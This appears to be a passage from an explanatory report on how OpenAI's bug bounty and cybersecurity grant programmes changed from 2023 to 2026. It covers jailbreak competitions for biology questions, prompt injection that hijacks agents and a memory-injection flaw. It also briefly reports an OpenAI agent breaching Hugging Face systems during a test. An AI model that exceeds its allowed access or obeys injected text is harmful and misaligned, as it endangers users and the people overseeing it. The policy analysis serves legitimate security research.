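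The two Boston studies set different tasks. In 2023 the models had to judge whether a piece of code was flawed, while the 2025 system started from a public report that a flaw existed, which is a large hint. The second study is still good evidence of progress, because the system had to demonstrate each flaw in running software. The 2025 paper credits four OpenAI employees with advice but does not mention a grant.

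### MIT's red teaming and the ban on offensive projects

The MIT project is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's rules. According to OpenAI, Stephen Moskal, Erik Hemberg and Una-May O'Reilly were exploring how to automate decisions and actions in red teaming. They were also testing AI agents on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players look for vulnerabilities in a controlled environment.

The project was defensive in the sense that red teamers have the owner's consent, but software that automates their attacks could also help people who don't have consent, and OpenAI wanted grantees to share their results as widely as possible. The Boston researchers faced the same problem in 2025. They acknowledged that attackers could use their system, limited their study to flaws with public patches and argued that defenders would gain more from realistic test cases.

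OpenAI did not define an offensive project in its announcement. The MIT grant makes sense if the company judged proposals by their purpose and setting, and the capture-the-flag work also helped with its aim of measuring what models can do. But a literal reading of the ban on offensive projects could easily have excluded the project, and applicants had no way to know which reading OpenAI would use.

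By February 2026, OpenAI was openly discussing this ambiguity. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gave the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or from someone planning to break into one. Under the new scheme, OpenAI would check users' identities and give trusted defenders fuller access to its models. Checking identities is more practical than dividing security research into offensive and defensive kinds, although the application form kept the ban.

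### The $10 million in credits

OpenAI announced Trusted Access on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity, and committed $10 million in API credits through the grant programme. That was ten times the original fund, but API credits were probably the form of funding that cost OpenAI least. The company wanted teams with "a proven track record" of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. An update reproduced in Grantable's grant listing, *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, described the new focus as "large-scale deployment of our models".

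The first recipients fit that description. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, published on 16 April 2026, names four security firms. Socket and Semgrep protect the outside components that programmers build into their software, while Calif and Trail of Bits combine AI models with human vulnerability researchers. The 2023 rules would have given a doctoral student with an untested idea a better chance.

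*Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program* (Gooding, 2026) describes what Socket does with the models. The company scans newly published open-source packages for malicious code, and it identified the malicious package used in an attack on Axios, a popular programming library, within six minutes of publication. Socket had been investing in this approach since before the programme existed, and Gooding reported the detection in the same post that announced the grant, so it is an example of work the credits might support rather than a result of them. Gooding also thought the attackers' old advantage was "starting to even out".

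On 22 June, Trail of Bits and OpenAI launched Patch the Planet, which pairs the firm's engineers and OpenAI's models with the people who maintain open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in its first week the effort found hundreds of bugs and produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects. The firm credited its partnership with Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cyber-defence initiative, so it is unclear whether the grant credits paid for any of this work.

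The models had clearly improved since the Boston tests of 2023, but false alarms were still a problem. Trail of Bits wrote that overstretched maintainers had to separate real vulnerabilities from "plausible-sounding false positives", so its engineers reviewed the findings. OpenAI acknowledged in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that "discovery alone does not protect users".

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access to the company's models and products, training, technical support and partnerships for people protecting essential services. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the company was under pressure at the time because one of its AI agents had breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. The new commitment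 was a thousand times the size of the 2023 fund, but the two are hard to compare because the value of subsidised access depends on the prices OpenAI sets for its own products.

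## How the bounty's pay and scope changed, mid-2023 to November 2026

In April 2023, people could report harmful model output to OpenAI only through a form, and the company did not pay for reports. Over the next five months, OpenAI joined or set up several other efforts to find such problems, but none was a standing offer to pay for jailbreaks.

### Public tests and invited experts in 2023

In May 2023 the White House and several AI companies were planning a mass test of chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. O'Brien (2023) reported in *White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the companies that had agreed to provide models. The organisers expected several thousand people to look for harmful behaviour, leaks of private information and biased assumptions, such as assuming that a doctor is a man.

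Rumman Chowdhury, who coordinated the event, called the existing approach "scattershot" because people posted their discoveries on Twitter and companies might or might not fix them. She planned to spend months afterwards on a report about common vulnerabilities and patterns. Such a report suits jailbreaks well because it doesn't have to establish whether each prompt is new. Chowdhury had also helped introduce rewards for finding algorithmic bias at DEF CON in 2021, two years before OpenAI rejected the idea of paying for flaws in a model's behaviour.

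In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies made a set of voluntary commitments, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) summarised. Under one of them, as set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies would either set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for outsiders who disclosed weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. OpenAI's bounty already covered ChatGPT, so the company could say that it already met this commitment through the second option, while still paying nothing for reports of unsafe behaviour.

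OpenAI started paying for some work on model behaviour in autumn 2023. On 19 September it announced the Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts who would test its models (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts*, 2023). It accepted applications until 1 December. OpenAI paid members for their contributions to a project and required them to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches red teaming network to root out AI risks*.

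Paying people for their work on a project avoids having to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. But OpenAI chose the members, and anyone else who made an unexpected discovery could still report it only through the form, without pay.

### Safe harbor for model research

Outside researchers also had less protection for testing a model than for testing a website. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies' safe harbors covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. The companies' terms of service prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests, and a researcher who broke those terms could lose access to the model or even be sued. Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax", but they knew of account suspensions by OpenAI and three other companies during public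 interest research.

The paper proposed that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, would extend the usual promise not to sue to research on models, and the company would not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. The second, a technical safe harbor, would commit the company to avoid suspending researchers' accounts. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal from their prompts, the paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers hear appeals afterwards.

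Before the paper came out, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found the scope still ambiguous. For instance, the word "academic" makes it unclear whether a hobbyist like Albert would be protected. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of seven companies, including OpenAI, but an appeals process is a weaker safeguard than the independent review they wanted.

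Researchers who did not use Bugcrowd could also have difficulty getting a reply. The security company Tenable found a prompt injection flaw that exposed what ChatGPT remembered about its users. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* gives a timeline of its attempts to report the flaw. On 23 December 2024, Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact and got an automatic reply referring it to Bugcrowd. A week later, it explained that it could not use the platform, and OpenAI answered that the bounty was "the only way for us to assist you". Later that day, an OpenAI employee confirmed that Tenable was using the right address, and Tenable sent its full report.

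On 3 January OpenAI added another person to the conversation. Tenable then asked for a status update six times between 12 January and 16 March 2025, and its timeline lists no reply. The advisory described the flaw as unpatched.

This is one company's account of one report, and OpenAI may have been working on the problem without saying so. Tenable also did not explain why it couldn't use Bugcrowd. Still, its experience contrasts sharply with the bounty's first days, when most submissions got a decision within three hours.

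### Higher maximums and a lower average

On 26 March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000, which it reserved for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". By the end of that month, almost two years after the launch, it had rewarded 209 reports, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025).

It also introduced temporary bonuses. Until 30 April it paid $400 to $13,000 for access control flaws, double the ordinary 2023 scale. In a common flaw of this kind, a website identifies each customer's record by a number but doesn't check who is requesting the record, so a user can change the number in a request and receive another customer's record.

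A year later, in the last days of March 2026, Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the total had reached 417. The pace had therefore roughly doubled, from about nine rewarded reports a month to about 17. The higher maximum reward may have attracted more researchers. But OpenAI also had more products to attack, including a web browser and agents that could connect to users' email and files, and AI models had become much better at finding flaws in code. The totals can't show how much each factor contributed.

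The average reward over the previous three months was $590.95, less than half the $1,287.50 that Bugcrowd's page showed just after the launch. Nobody can have won the maximum of $100,000 in that period. Even if every other reward had been the original minimum of $200, it would have taken more than 250 rewards to bring the average down that far, and OpenAI had made only 208 in the whole year. If a quarter of those came in the three months, OpenAI paid out about $31,000 in that period.

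The low average payout means that the advertised maximum was a poor guide to what a researcher could expect to earn. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was stingy, since researchers may find mostly minor flaws in a well-protected system.

At the start of November 2026 OpenAI raised its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that the midpoints of these ranges had more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base maximum for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000, so the $172,000 in the headline depends on $72,000 of bonuses. The higher ordinary ranges will probably affect many more people than the new top payout. The range for low-severity flaws did not rise, however, and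 if these flaws still make up a large share of the rewards, the average reward will rise by much less than a factor of four.

OpenAI pays bonuses for high-quality reports, which multiply the base reward, and for regular contributions, through a five-tier loyalty scheme. It also runs short campaigns with separate money for people who test new features. OpenAI said a reliable demonstration of a flaw helps its engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker could exploit it and understand its effects. Such a demonstration also helps rule out the false alarms that AI tools produce.

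Researchers with unpaid reports would receive the new rates. OpenAI would also make up any difference on findings it had paid for in the previous 30 days, so people who had reported promptly in October did not lose much by doing so.

OpenAI's engineers were also using the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, in a project called Defense Factory. On 2 November OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would join its staff in testing its defences with the same models. If the models catch most of the easy flaws, outsiders will need to spend longer on each discovery, which would be a good reason to pay them more.

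### Ten questions and one prompt

OpenAI began to pay for a narrow class of jailbreaks in July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) was a competition to defeat the safeguards of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI wrote ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts. Each attempt had to start from a clean chat, so contestants could not prepare the model with earlier messages.

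That September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes for a newer model. Contestants now also had to avoid triggering moderation, the checks that flag forbidden content.

A fixed set of questions makes jailbreaks much easier to judge. The company decides in advance which answers would be dangerous, so its staff don't have to argue with researchers about whether an output is harmful enough. They can test a claim by entering the prompt in a new chat with each question. Only the first person to succeed wins the main prize, so rewording somebody else's jailbreak doesn't earn a second one. The design resembles Albert's 2023 proposal to reward jailbreaks against a finite test set.

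Requiring one prompt to work on all ten questions also filters out lucky results. If a prompt had an 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, and the results were independent, it would get all ten answers in a single run only about 11% of the time. A real jailbreak's results would probably not be independent, since a prompt that defeats the safeguards on one question is more likely to defeat them on the next, but passing all ten is still a much stricter test than getting one alarming answer.

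The strict rules can exclude useful findings from the main prize. A prompt that produces nine dangerous answers out of ten may be nearly as useful to a criminal as one that produces all ten, yet it qualified only for a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion. A second researcher who defeated the model in a different way was not entitled to the main prize either, although OpenAI would presumably want to know about both weaknesses.

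The competitions were also closed to the public. OpenAI invited some researchers and selected others from applications, and nondisclosure agreements covered every prompt, answer and finding. Secrecy is easier to justify for a universal jailbreak than for a website flaw, because publishing the jailbreak could help people cause serious harm. But this secrecy means outsiders can't judge how hard the questions were or how close anyone came to answering them.

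In April 2026 OpenAI reduced the test to five questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize and covered GPT-5.5 only in the Codex desktop app. A given prompt is more likely to pass a test with fewer questions, unless the questions are harder. On 9 July OpenAI made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme remained private.

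### The Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened the Safety Bug Bounty to the public for problems that pose a risk of harm or abuse but are not conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Much of the program covered AI agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot that only writes text because they can act on a user's behalf. It also accepted reports of models revealing proprietary information about their reasoning, and of ways to get around account bans or controls on automated use.

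The scope widened most clearly for prompt injection. Under the 2023 rules, a researcher had to show a verifiable effect on the security of an in-scope service. The new programme explicitly paid for reports of text that hijacked someone else's agent and made it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, provided the attack worked at least half the time.

A bounty program for models needs a threshold like this because a model can give different answers to the same input. An ordinary software flaw usually works every time under the same conditions, so one successful test is convincing, but a prompt injection may work for the researcher and fail for the person checking the report. If it works half the time, it has only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, so triage staff can confirm it quickly. They can also run it repeatedly and count the successes, which gives them and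 the researcher a definite result to discuss.

But the 50% threshold, though convenient for staff, is a poor measure of danger. If an attacker hides text on a page that 1,000 agents read, an injection that works 5% of the time will hijack about 50 of them. A report of that injection would not qualify unless OpenAI made an exception.

OpenAI left itself room to consider other flaws case by case if they led directly to user harm and had "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation requirement keeps OpenAI's 2023 preference for discrete, fixable bugs. If an agent obeys text in an email, for example, a specific change can sometimes make it safer, such as having it ask the user before it sends anything.

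Jailbreaks stayed out of scope. OpenAI gave two mild examples, a model that uses rude language and one that gives information anyone can find with a search engine. It directed researchers interested in more serious harms to its private campaigns, such as the biology bounty. Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak on a subject that no campaign covers at the time still has no clear claim to payment.

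The Safety Bug Bounty paid up to $7,500, Quinn reported, and its first two rewards averaged $500. The maximum for security flaws is $100,000. The difference may matter less in practice, because OpenAI's teams can transfer reports between the two programmes. A report of an injection that gave an attacker access to private accounts might well end up in the security programme, which pays more.

### OpenAI and other AI companies

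OpenAI's reluctance to pay for jailbreaks was normal in the industry. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

The study's figure of 27% for jailbreaks covers only the 11 companies whose policies mentioned them. Three of those companies accepted jailbreaks, which is about 1% of all 264 in the study. Of the 14 companies whose policies mentioned prompt injection, ten accepted it. Companies were most willing to accept AI flaws they could describe in ordinary security terms, such as access to another customer's data.

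Their reasons for excluding other flaws overlapped with OpenAI's. Eight companies said the problems had too little demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that nobody could reproduce the results consistently. Only two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch the flaws. Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a good reason to treat a jailbreak differently from an attack on other customers, but it doesn't apply when the model's answer helps the user harm someone else.

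Piao and colleagues put OpenAI among eight "back channel" companies, which accepted reports about AI behaviour through a separate route and paid nothing for them. They rated nine others, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, as active supporters of AI reports. The classification was fair for OpenAI's public rules at the time. But the study's data ended in August 2025 and it could not measure private programmes, so it left out the Safety Bug Bounty and OpenAI's biology competitions. Quinn noted that Anthropic had also offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in 2025, the same as OpenAI's top biology prize that year.

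The study also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overstates the share of problems that attract reporters and misses security flaws that companies fix quietly. Piao and colleagues recommended that companies at least track offensive or false output and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm, but they did not conclude that bounties should cover such output.
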